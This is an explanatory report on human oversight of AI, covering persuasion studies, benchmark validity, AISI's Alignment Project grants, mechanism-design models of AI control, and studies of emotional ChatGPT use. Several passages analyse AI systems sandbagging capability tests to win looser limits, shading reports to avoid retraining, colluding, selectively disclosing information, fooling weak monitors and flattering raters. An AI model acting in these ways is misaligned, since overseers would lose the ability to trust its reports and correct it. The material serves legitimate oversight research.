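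Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages, and their accuracy scores correlated closely with the automated ones (r = 0.84). But one version of GPT-4o had written all 198, and the automated checker was also a version of GPT-4o. This makes the accuracy comparisons between different companies' models less certain than those between different instructions given to the same model.

### What this means for human judges

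The participants gave opinions on political questions that mostly have no right answer, whereas raters and debate judges have to find one. The experiments therefore can't show how often a persuasive model would lead a judge to the wrong verdict, but they do show what happens when people's reactions are the only measure of success. The persuasion reward model resembles the one in RLHF, except that it predicts how far people will change their minds. The researchers used it only to choose among 12 or 20 possible replies, and accuracy still fell. Full training would push the model much harder to find whatever changes people's minds.

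Judges could resist this if they noticed false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), largely the same team tested newer models and found almost no relationship (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how much listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The researchers warn that an AI system with the wrong goals could use persuasion on its auditors.

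The researchers also made the models less persuasive by limiting them to human length and speed. Without these limits, the models had beaten 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. They wrote about 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote about 54. With the limits, a model made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool. This suggests that a word limit could protect human judges, as it did the AI judge in Kenton and colleagues' debate training, though it would harm honest explanations in the same way.

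A judge with a perfect fact-checker could still be misled. "Even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission," Rand says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Ought's judges often missed such omissions. A debate opponent could point them out, but these experiments had only one persuader at a time.

### A year from the first conversation to the journal

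The conversations took place between 4 December 2024 and 12 May 2025. The preprint appeared about two months later, in July, and the *Science* article followed nearly five months after that, on 4 December 2025.

The most advanced models in the article were GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and an early version of Grok 3, and their makers had released successors by the time it appeared. Another team had tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 on over 6,000 people in November 2025. That team's preprint, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), came out the following March. Models also changed during Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o came out almost four months into their data collection, and its 3.5-point advantage over the older version was larger than the gain they predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing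 power.

Readers couldn't learn from the article how persuasive the best chatbot available in December 2025 was, but its main explanation held up. In the 2026 experiments, the number of checkable claims again predicted persuasion very well, among both people and newer models. The team had also suggested in 2025 that AI systems might overtake elite human persuaders because they can produce so much information so quickly, and its later experiments supported this. A study that compares causes will probably stay useful longer than one that ranks products. Irving and Askell had expected much the same of comparisons between forms of debate.

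The preprint removed much of the delay for outsiders, and AISI's staff knew the results before anyone else. For the accepted version, the researchers added the number of individual participants, the baseline effects and a discussion of limitations, but the main results stayed the same. These additions make the article easier to interpret, but they would rarely be worth a five-month wait for someone deciding whether to release a model. Publishing both versions suited everyone, because a *Science* article is very valuable to the academics.

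### Persuasion outside a paid survey

Participants in these experiments were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people do in ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged this, and a field experiment has since shown how much it matters. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and gave it to 3,160 American voters. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began quietly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Other users had an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

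Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The gap is partly because the subject never came up in conversation for 40% of the covert group. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations per person, so passing remarks were evidently much weaker than a conversation devoted to the subject. A company willing to annoy its users could make its chatbot pushier than this one. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

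That is reassuring about elections, but much less so about human oversight of AI. Raters and debate judges are paid to read an argument to the end, much like participants in a survey experiment, so the larger effect is more relevant to them.

Velez and colleagues finished collecting data on 1 October 2026 and dated their preprint 25 November. They used AI tools in the design, analysis and writing, which may have helped them finish the preprint within eight weeks. The covert persuasion also lasted eight weeks, and AI tools could not have shortened that period.

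Opinions may also be a poor guide to actions, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both, and found sizable effects on political behaviour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let people give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A model raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered people a new chance to donate and could no longer detect an effect from either the model or the fundraisers.

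### Construct validity, with a maths test as the example

Psychologists would call the gap between a survey and an election a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. They developed the idea in the 1950s for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits. Many qualities that people want to measure in AI systems, such as reasoning or harmlessness, are equally hard to observe.

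*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing language models. Its worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of primary-school arithmetic word problems. One might ask how many pencils are left if somebody buys three packs of twelve and gives away eight. A model scores a point if its final answer exactly matches the correct one. GSM8K's creators presented it as a way of examining models' informal reasoning.

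A high score might show that a model reasons well, but it could also have other causes. The model may be good at arithmetic, or may have seen the questions and answers in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Models do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that contamination has raised some scores. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and check GSM8K against each:

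| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | Its creators do, but they don't separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning |
| Measure only that | Arithmetic slips can lower a score. The creators gave their own model a calculator, but didn't make this part of the test |
| Choose representative questions | The questions are varied and people checked them, but the test doesn't include reworded versions |
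| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The creators wrote new questions, so this doesn't arise |
| Prepare for contamination | It has no secret set of questions for later checks |
| Use statistics to compare models | The creators ran models several times and reported how much the scores varied |
| Analyse the errors | They didn't |
| Explain why the test is valid | They compare it with other maths tests, but don't discuss how maths problems relate to reasoning in general |

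Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid test of school maths. Treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning is problematic.

### Reviewing 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the articles, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each. The whole team had 42 members, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025). Summerfield, a senior researcher on the persuasion study, was also on the team.

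Only 16% of the benchmark articles, or about 71, used statistical tests or gave any estimate of uncertainty when comparing results. Omitting these can easily mislead readers. If one model answers 160 out of 200 questions correctly and another answers 166, the second scores 3 percentage points higher, but the true difference could be nearly 8 points more or less than that, so the first model might well be better. Testing both models on the same questions can reduce this uncertainty, but only if researchers do the calculation.

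About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas. Just over half (53%) offered evidence that the benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% relied partly on questions that were easy to obtain, which can subtly distort the results. For example, an exam taken without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score on it doesn't show how well a model calculates with harder numbers.

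Bean and colleagues recommend that when people rate a model's answers, researchers describe who the raters are and report how much they disagree, instead of reducing their ratings to a single figure. Social choice theorists raised similar objections to developers who keep only the majority's choice.

The percentages are approximate because most articles had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 articles, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, so it can't show whether company evaluators are more careful. It also lagged behind the field, since its newest benchmarks dated from 2024 and the conference accepted it in 2025.

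### Evaluation as social science

Bean and colleagues mostly advise people who are already building a test. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that many of the mistakes happen earlier, when researchers go straight from a vague idea to writing questions. Most of the team worked at Microsoft Research, and others were at the University of Michigan and Stanford. They point out that social scientists have spent over fifty years measuring abstract and disputed things such as ideology, democracy and media bias, and that evaluating generative AI presents the same kind of problem.

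They adapt a four-level framework from political science. The first level is the broad idea, including everything people might mean by it. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition, including what they would expect to observe. They then build instruments, such as questions, rater instructions and scoring rules, and use them to produce measurements. At each stage they look for evidence of a problem, and go back if they find any.

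Mathematical reasoning shows why the second level matters. The MATH benchmark defines it as the ability to solve problems, while FrontierMath focuses on what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A model could do well on one and badly on the other even if neither test is faulty. Some maths scores also depend on how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

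An explicit definition also lets more people contribute. In Wallach and colleagues' main example, researchers want to count how often a chatbot demeans certain groups. Disabled people who read a page of definitions might point out that it overlooks a common form of condescension, describing them as "inspirational". They probably couldn't spot that omission by reading the code that does the counting.

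### The case for quick, rough tests

One could object that someone with two weeks to test a model before its release can't wait for all this, and that by the time a careful test is ready, models may have improved so much that they all get nearly full marks. Wallach and colleagues have heard milder versions of this objection in conversation. Some people told them that current evaluations "kind of work", and others that they had no time or money to talk to social scientists. Wallach and colleagues answer that rough tests are no longer good enough now that people use these systems so widely. They add that researchers can use the framework without talking to a social scientist, although for high-stakes measurements they probably should.

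The objection is stronger against some recommendations than others. Calculating the uncertainty in a score takes minutes, and reading fifty wrong answers to see what caused them takes an afternoon. Writing hundreds of new questions, or testing whether a score predicts behaviour in ordinary use, can take months. Bean and colleagues accept that few benchmarks will meet every recommendation, and ask researchers to explain the ones they skip. A good definition also lasts longer than the questions based on it, so an evaluator can prepare it before the next model arrives and replace only the questions that have become too easy.

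The persuasion research supports both sides. Survey experiments gave AISI useful results on 19 models within months and identified which techniques deserved attention. If AISI had insisted on a field experiment first, it would have learned much less in 2025. But a government that used the survey figures to forecast chatbots' effect on an election could have been wrong by a factor of ten. A rough test like this is more trustworthy when a model fails it. If a chatbot can't persuade people paid to listen, it probably won't persuade them in everyday use, but if it does persuade them, its everyday effect is still unknown.

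### Signs of change in 2026

Some researchers have tried to measure construct validity statistically. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the principle that if several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on unrelated tests. It applies the kind of statistical models psychologists use to find a common ability behind many test scores. An evaluator could do this with existing scores, which takes much less work than building a new test. But contamination might raise a model's scores on several maths benchmarks at once, so agreement between them wouldn't prove that they measure reasoning.

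AISI's own persuasion research in 2026 followed many of the recommended practices. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues registered their analyses in advance, compared the models with several groups of people, reported the uncertainty in their estimates and measured real donations as well as opinions. This is evidence that a government evaluator can work to academic standards on recent models. Many of the same people had worked in much the same way on the 2025 study, so the 2026 research isn't evidence that the benchmark review changed anyone's methods.

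The recommendations weren't new. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean quotes an academic reviewer who called them "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". If so, many benchmark authors probably know that they should report uncertainty and still leave it out, perhaps because conferences accept their papers anyway. A conference requirement could change this faster than another set of guidelines. It is harder to require authors to define a disputed idea such as harmlessness, and a social scientist on the team would probably help most with that.

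## The UK Alignment Project: paying economists and cognitive scientists to work on alignment

AISI staff worked alongside academics on the persuasion study. AISI also pays researchers elsewhere to do their own alignment research through the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. Cognitive scientists and economists can apply, as can mathematicians and computer scientists.

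### The money and who got it

The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and two British public research funders. Amazon Web Services provided up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's launch statement. OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government department joined later. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

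AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. It funded 60, with an average grant of around £450,000. One grant pays five researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen to work full time for two years on whether AI models can detect when they are being tested.

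AISI wrote in *Our priority research areas* that it expected to take new applications in summer 2026, but that round didn't open. By August it had announced on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, but the most likely one is that Geoffrey Irving and others on the team that ran the fund had left to start Resolution.

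### An agenda for people new to the subject

In 2019, Irving and Askell couldn't specify all the experiments they wanted from social scientists. Six years later, AISI had a long list of questions sorted by discipline and advised readers to go straight to their own section. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that solving the problem will take researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". The economics section lists papers on persuasion and delegation that are familiar to economists, each with a question about how the result changes when one party is an AI system.

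When AISI posted the agenda on LessWrong, it said it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates. It also admitted that many of the questions concern debate and scalable oversight because its own teams had worked on those topics. The fund's seven expert advisers include a psychology professor, Marcelo Mattar of NYU, but no economist.

### The questions for cognitive scientists

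Much of the cognitive science section follows up the 2019 essay. It describes a model that knows more about a task than the people rating its answers, who may have weaker AI systems to help them. There is a ground truth, even if the raters can't see it. AISI treats this as a mechanism design problem, in which researchers look for rules that produce good training despite the raters' limitations.

AISI asks whether developers should discount individual hesitant choices, or discount everything from people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Suppose three people compare two answers, and one of them is right 90% of the time while the other two are right 60% of the time. A majority vote will be right about 79% of the time, which is worse than using the best rater alone. If the developer weights each vote by the rater's accuracy, the best rater outvotes the others and accuracy rises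 to 90%. But the developer usually doesn't know how accurate the raters are, only how sure they say they are. If votes are weighted by stated confidence and one of the weaker raters is sure enough to outvote the other two, accuracy falls to 60%.

Another question in the agenda is whether raters should discuss their choices first. The agenda cites earlier research in which discussion greatly improved a group's accuracy. But in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment, pooling independent verdicts helped and discussion didn't, so the answer probably depends on the task and on how people talk to each other.

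Giving raters more time to think also means the developer gets fewer ratings. Suppose a rater is right 70% of the time after one minute and 80% after three. In an hour, the rater can make 60 quick judgements or 20 slow ones. If the mistakes are random, the quick judgements carry more information, about 7.1 bits compared with 5.6. But if the mistakes come from a shared bias that longer thought removes, the slow judgements may be much more valuable. In theory, people should spend little time on very easy choices and also on very hard ones, where thinking longer achieves nothing. AISI also wants to know whether raters of AI answers do this.

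Other questions concern what raters can find out for themselves. People who don't understand a subject often judge an expert by tone or confidence, and AISI asks whether AI systems give comparable signals that actually indicate reliability. It also asks what happens when raters can question the model, and whether they choose the most informative questions.

A second group of problems involves running oversight methods with people, who can play the AI's part where models aren't yet good enough. Later debate experiments, including NYU's, left out Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination. AISI would like someone to test whether it helps, even though human debaters can only roughly imitate it. AISI also proposes trying prover–estimator debate, the 2025 response to obfuscated arguments, with human participants.

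AISI knew of no earlier work on its question about the stability of oversight methods. A method is stable if a small change in its input doesn't produce a very different verdict. The theory behind prover–estimator debate assumes something like this. A simple test would be to show two groups of judges the same debate, with one sentence reworded for the second group, and count how many verdicts change. If many did, the theory would be a poor guide to debates judged by people.

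No Alignment Project-funded experiment on human raters or judges appears to have come out by early December 2026. That isn't surprising, since AISI planned to choose the projects in November 2025 and the NYU team had needed nearly a year to get from its first pilots to final results. Theorists can publish sooner. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), by computer scientists partly funded by the project, came out in October and describes a new protocol, with an implementation and experiments. The team used AI tools to write much of the code, but psychologists still have to recruit participants and wait for them.

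### The questions for economists

AISI's economics section covers what a strategic AI system would choose to reveal, how to design rules when nobody knows everything the system can do, how limits on reasoning change behaviour, and how AI systems might collude.

Some of the questions take a standard model and remove an assumption. For example, an AI adviser whose developer can retrain it may say whatever makes retraining less likely. AISI asks how that would change a debate, and also how to reward forecasts that affect what they predict. If an AI system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A system rewarded for accuracy would then have an incentive to cause the failure.

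The questions on collusion are directly relevant to debate and peer prediction, since both need systems that act independently. AI systems may be able to show each other their code or reasoning, which would make their promises to each other more credible than most human promises. AISI wants a precise definition of the independence these methods need. Developers currently have no agreed way to judge whether two different models, or two copies of one model, are independent enough to serve as debater and opponent.

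### Information design

Information design is the counterpart of mechanism design. The designer takes the rewards as given and chooses what information people receive, to influence what they do. The best-known model, by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow (2011), shows how much a persuader can achieve without lying.

Suppose an AI system tests software updates for a company and aims to get as many installed as possible. 20% of updates are safe, and the company will install one if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. If the system reveals everything, the company installs 20% of updates, and if it reveals nothing, the company installs none. The system's best plan is to approve every safe update and a quarter of the unsafe ones. It then approves 40% of all updates, and half of those are safe, so the company installs them. The company knows how the approvals work and still installs twice as many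 updates as it would with full information.

AISI asks whether the person receiving the information can do anything about this. In the example, the company could commit to installing only updates that are at least 80% likely to be safe. The AI system could then approve at most one in sixteen of the unsafe updates, so the company would install 5 unsafe updates in every 100 it considered instead of 20, along with all the safe ones. But the company would have to keep to its rule even when it saw an update that was 60% likely to be safe, which it would like to install. The example combines the two fields because the company sets a rule to change what the AI system chooses to reveal.

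### Bergemann and Morris's project

AISI has funded Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, whose work shaped its questions. Its agenda cites their survey of information design and their paper on robust mechanism design as starting points. AISI announced two lines of research. One is about how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. The other, "memory design", starts from the fact that developers can make AI systems forget.

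*Conditional Recall* (2025), by other researchers, suggests why forgetting might be useful. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, but after seeing it has no need to pay. An AI agent could inspect the information and forget it if it decides not to buy, which people can't promise to do.

The project's first paper on alignment, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), addresses a more basic problem, in which a designer doesn't know an AI system's preferences, capabilities or information. Andrew Koh works at Columbia and Google DeepMind. The paper is dated 2 September 2026 and marked as preliminary.

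Their main assumption is that an AI system can hide an ability but can't fake one. A model that can write a computer virus can fail a test of virus writing on purpose, while a model that can't write one won't pass. The designer's rules have to make the system both honest about itself and obedient, because it may fail at both at once. It might pretend to be weak, receive generous permissions as a result, and then misuse them.

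#### When a model has a reason to fail a test

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. AI companies restrict models that score high on tests of dangerous abilities, so a model that understands this policy has a reason to score low. Bergemann and colleagues ask when such tests are still useful. Their analysis is abstract, but a spending limit illustrates it.

Suppose an AI agent handles tasks that each need between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. The agent knows how much each task needs but prefers to overspend by a fixed sum. The developer wants to minimise the average squared difference between what the agent spends and what the task needs. A tight spending limit prevents overspending but leaves expensive tasks short of money. The best limit is $100 minus the fixed sum.

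Suppose there are two kinds of agent. The weak kind can't spend more than $70 and likes to overspend by $10, so it needs no limit below $70. The strong kind can spend any amount and likes to overspend by $40, so its limit should be $60. If the developer sets limits by test score, the strong agent will fail the test on purpose to get the $70 limit. The developer can prevent this only by giving the strong agent a limit of at least $70. If the two kinds are equally common, the best policy is a $70 limit for both, which the developer could set without a test.

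If instead the weak agent overspends by $40 and the strong one by $10, the right limits are $60 for the weak agent and $90 for the strong one. The test then works perfectly, because the strong agent gains by showing what it can do and the weak agent can't imitate it. In this model, capability tests help only to the extent that more capable systems deserve more freedom. Developers' policies often assume that more capable systems need tighter restrictions, which is the case where a strategic system would cheat. This simple result is useful, but it assumes a system that can predict how its score will affect its treatment and can control the score precisely.

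#### Two reviewers who both want to launch

Bergemann and colleagues also extend peer prediction from reports to actions. In a version of their example, two AI systems review products, half of which are faulty. If a product is faulty, exactly one reviewer, chosen at random, sees a warning sign; otherwise neither does. The developer wants to launch only sound products, but each reviewer always prefers a launch.

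A reviewer who finds nothing should think there is a two-thirds chance that the other found nothing either. A reviewer who sees a warning knows that the other didn't. The developer scores each report by how well these beliefs predict the other report, using the quadratic rule from Miller and colleagues' work:

| A reviewer's report | Score if the other reports "clear" | Score if the other reports "warning" |
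|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Warning" | 1 | −1 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer who found nothing expects 5/9 for saying so and 1/3 for inventing a warning. A reviewer who saw a warning gets 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it, so honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. The developer also subtracts whatever the reviewer would gain from a launch, and forbids any action other than the one the two reports call for. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind can produce any behaviour the systems are capable of, provided that systems of different types have different beliefs about each other.

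This strong result depends on strong assumptions. The developer must know what each type of system wants and believes, and must be able to make rewards as large as necessary. The developer in Qiu and colleagues' experiments needed no such knowledge, because a small model estimated how well one answer predicted another. Honesty is also only one of the possible equilibria. If one reviewer always says "warning" and the other always says "clear", neither gains by changing, and the developer never launches anything. Bergemann and colleagues prove only that the honest equilibrium exists, and leave the problem of preventing collusion for later.

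#### A weak monitor for a strong agent

In the example closest to scalable oversight, a weak AI system monitors a strong one. In the spending tasks, the monitor can't tell how much a task needs, but it can tell how biased the agent is towards overspending, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor is also biased, towards giving every task $10 too much. The developer can let it do one of three things: choose between the agent and a fixed payment of $50, set minimum and maximum amounts, or design the agent's rewards. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) implied by Bergemann and colleagues' formulas.

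| What the monitor controls | Agent with no bias | Agent that overspends by $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or rejection | $0 | $30 |
| Minimum and maximum amounts | $5 | $25 |
| The agent's rewards | $10 | $10 |

A monitor that controls the rewards can remove the agent's bias completely, but it replaces that bias with its own. With these numbers, the developer should let the monitor only approve or reject if fewer than about 9% of agents are biased, give it limited control of the rewards if the share is between about 9% and 12%, and give it full control if the share is higher.

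Bergemann and colleagues then design a set of rewards that removes both biases. The monitor reports how much the agent overspends, and the rewards cancel exactly that amount. Only if the monitor misreports do the rewards also make two absurd actions attractive to the agent, one of which is spending $180. Suppose the agent overspends by $30 and the monitor reports $20, to keep the extra $10 of overspending. The agent will then spend $180 on every task that needs more than $90. This hurts the monitor more than the extra $10 helps it, so it reports truthfully. The developer needs to know only roughly how biased the monitor could be.

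The proof is sound, but a developer would have good reason not to build this, because it depends on the monitor reading the agent perfectly. If the monitor mistakenly underestimates the overspending by $5, the agent spends $180 on the most expensive 5% of tasks. If the absurd action were worse than overspending, few people would want to leave it available as a threat. A natural next step would be a version that tolerates mistakes.

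Bergemann and colleagues call their examples "deliberately stylized" and hope they will lead to experiments. They ran none themselves, so they haven't yet shown that any AI system responds to these incentives as the model predicts. They also mostly leave memory and behaviour over time to future work. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), published by other economists the following month, cites their paper and a separate one in which Bergemann, Morris and Tibor Heumann combine mechanism design and information design in a single framework.

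It is hard to say how much of this is due to the grant, since economists had begun to work on such questions without one. Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025), on delegating to an AI system that may be hostile, came out before AISI had chosen any projects. It observes that a hostile system can do damage just by reporting that useful evidence is useless. Bergemann and Morris might well have turned to AI anyway, but the grant probably affected which problems they chose, since their examples closely match AISI's agenda.

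### Earlier attempts on less money

The Future of Life Institute funded this kind of work before AISI did. Its *Mechanism Design for AI Architectures* describes a $200,000 grant to David Parkes, a Harvard computer scientist who works on economic theory. Parkes proposed to study how to coordinate many AI systems with different owners while protecting privacy. The project had little to do with human feedback, and one grant could do little to draw other economists into the field.

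Rubi Hudson, an economics PhD student then working on AI safety in Berkeley, tried a cheaper approach, a reading group. In *Announcing* (2022), the post inviting people to join, Hudson observed that many safety researchers were enthusiastic about mechanism design but few had used it, and attributed this to a shortage of people who knew both subjects and a lack of "shovel-ready problems". Members would meet online once a week for twelve weeks and spend about eight hours a week on the group, mostly reading, and anyone who repeatedly skimmed the papers would have to leave.

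Hudson expected five to eight people, typically economics PhD students who already knew the basics of AI safety. The group continued well past the twelve weeks, and its reading list, *Mechanism Design for AI Safety*, covers at least 24 meetings. In February 2023 the group, which called itself MDAIS, was planning a retreat in Miami to write a research agenda.

The reading group has several links to AISI's fund. Cecilia Wood, who commented on drafts of Hudson's announcement, posted AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025) on the Alignment Forum. That agenda cites Hudson's later work on forecasts that affect what they predict, and Bergemann and colleagues thank both Hudson and Wood. The reading group may not have made the difference, because people with these interests would probably have met anyway. But AISI's agenda supplied the well-defined problems Hudson had found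 missing, and people who had learned both subjects helped write it. A reading group costs almost nothing, so this one looks like a very good investment even if it deserves only a little of the credit.

### Resolution and the case for working in-house

In June 2026, some of the people behind the Alignment Project took a different approach by helping to start a non-profit called Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that the researchers starting it came from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a small group that studies the theory of how neural networks learn. The founders include Irving and Jacob Pfau, both of whom Bergemann and colleagues thank. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

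In July, Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The total is more than four times what the Alignment Project divided among 60 projects. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls the grant its largest ever for AI safety.

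Resolution's founders believe that AI systems far more capable than people may arrive within a few years, and that useful ideas will come from combining several fields. Debate theorists, for example, may prove that honest behaviour is an equilibrium, but they need people who understand training to say whether a model would ever reach it. Colleagues in one building can discuss this every day, while separate groups that talk every six months would have only six discussions in three years. A large organisation can also afford the security that companies may demand before they share their best models. Resolution contrasts its plans with work that proceeds "at academic speed".

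The argument about speed is partly right. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. AISI planned to decide eight to ten weeks after the deadline, which is quick for a public fund with over 800 applications. Bergemann and colleagues' preliminary paper, however, came out about ten months after AISI planned to make its decisions, and economics journals can take years to publish a final version. Working in-house doesn't guarantee useful results in time either. A new researcher at Resolution, whose plans include better foundations for game theory, writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that most AI safety work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon.

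Academics can also acquire context without joining an organisation. Bergemann and colleagues, who had people inside the field to talk to, discuss recent experiments on sandbagging, peer prediction between models and debate training. To help grant recipients gain this kind of context, AISI offered them an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with. Such help is fragile because it depends on a few individuals. When members of AISI's alignment team left for Resolution, some academics may have lost the people who understood their projects best, and they had no second round to apply to.

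Grants can reach more academics than hiring can. Resolution pays well above academic rates, but few professors will give up a tenured post, as one of its founders, Daniel Murfet, did in mathematics. A professor can accept a grant for one project and keep their post, and AISI found applicants at 466 institutions. Resolution mainly wants experienced researchers and doesn't plan to train beginners. Its founders admit that recruiting senior people may reduce the opportunities for junior ones.

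Both arrangements offer some independence from AI companies. In *Advancing independent research AI alignment*, OpenAI gives this as a reason for contributing to the Alignment Project, since outsiders can pursue ideas that the leading laboratories don't. Resolution's founders decided against joining a laboratory, partly because they "might need to yell" if alignment turns out to be harder than companies assume. They also think that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches. A university economist is free to say the same things but has to apply for another grant in a year or two, while Resolution has enough money to wait longer before seeking more.

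For research on human feedback, the fields a funder supports matter more than its speed. Resolution lists debate, learning theory and mechanism design among its areas of interest, but not psychology or experiments on human judges. It says the list may change, and its small budget for outside grants could pay for a study of raters. For now, a cognitive scientist who wants to test whether rewording sentences changes judges' verdicts has a better chance with AISI's next academic grants.

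## Company data and academic independence

AISI's grants can pay for new experiments on raters, but they can't provide records of how millions of people already use a commercial chatbot. Only the company has those, and it has an interest in what researchers find in them. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of people who turn to ChatGPT for emotional support or companionship. This matters for human feedback because a model trained on users' ratings can learn to flatter them or mirror their moods. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) call this "social reward hacking" in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Users might rate such conversations highly but end up worse off, so somebody has to measure their well-being separately.

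### The four-week trial

The researchers recruited 2,539 American adults online and gave each a special ChatGPT account to use for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Those who finished received $100. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT. One replied only in text, one spoke in an engaging manner, and one spoke in a distant, professional manner. They also assigned each person either a daily personal topic, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, a daily practical topic, such as budgeting, or free choice of what to talk about. This made nine groups, with an average of 109 people finishing in each.

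Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and signs of addiction to it. On average, participants ended the month less lonely but socialising less. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that no group went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

People who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, and those with less social contact at the start tended to talk slightly more. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.22, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. Most people did little more than the minimum, averaging just over five minutes a day. Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the MIT researchers, warned against reading too much into the link with heavy use in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study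 Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

The results for voice are harder to interpret. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text. But a voice may make people talk for longer. If so, adjusting for time could remove part of the voice's effect, and the comparison loses the protection of random assignment. Phang and colleagues also contradict themselves, reporting in one passage both that the advantage appears after this adjustment and that it largely disappears. The joint summary, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), gives a clearer version, in which voice was associated with better well-being when people used it briefly and worse well-being when they used it for long periods every day.

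According to the same summary, the engaging voice did no more harm than the neutral voice or text. This is reassuring about the average user, but the trial was too small to rule out harm to a vulnerable minority. With about 327 people per version, it could reliably detect only average differences of roughly 0.22 standard deviations or more. If an engaging voice harmed 5% of users by a full standard deviation, the average would move by only 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting that would have taken more than 6,000 people per version. Fewer than 40% of those recruited finished the trial, and if people who felt worse were more likely to drop out, the results are too favourable.

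### Conversations that nobody read

For OpenAI's own study, its researchers wrote 25 automated classifiers, each of which uses a language model to answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user "honey" or "sweetie". They ran about 36 million classifications on just over 3 million conversations. The joint summary describes this as an analysis of nearly 40 million "interactions", which seems to count classifications rather than conversations and makes the sample sound more than ten times larger than it was.

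The researchers looked closely at anyone who, on any day of the study, was among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. Most classifiers rarely or never flagged conversations from most of the roughly 6,000 such users who spoke mainly English. A small number of users, whom a trial with a thousand participants will mostly miss, were flagged in more than half of their conversations.

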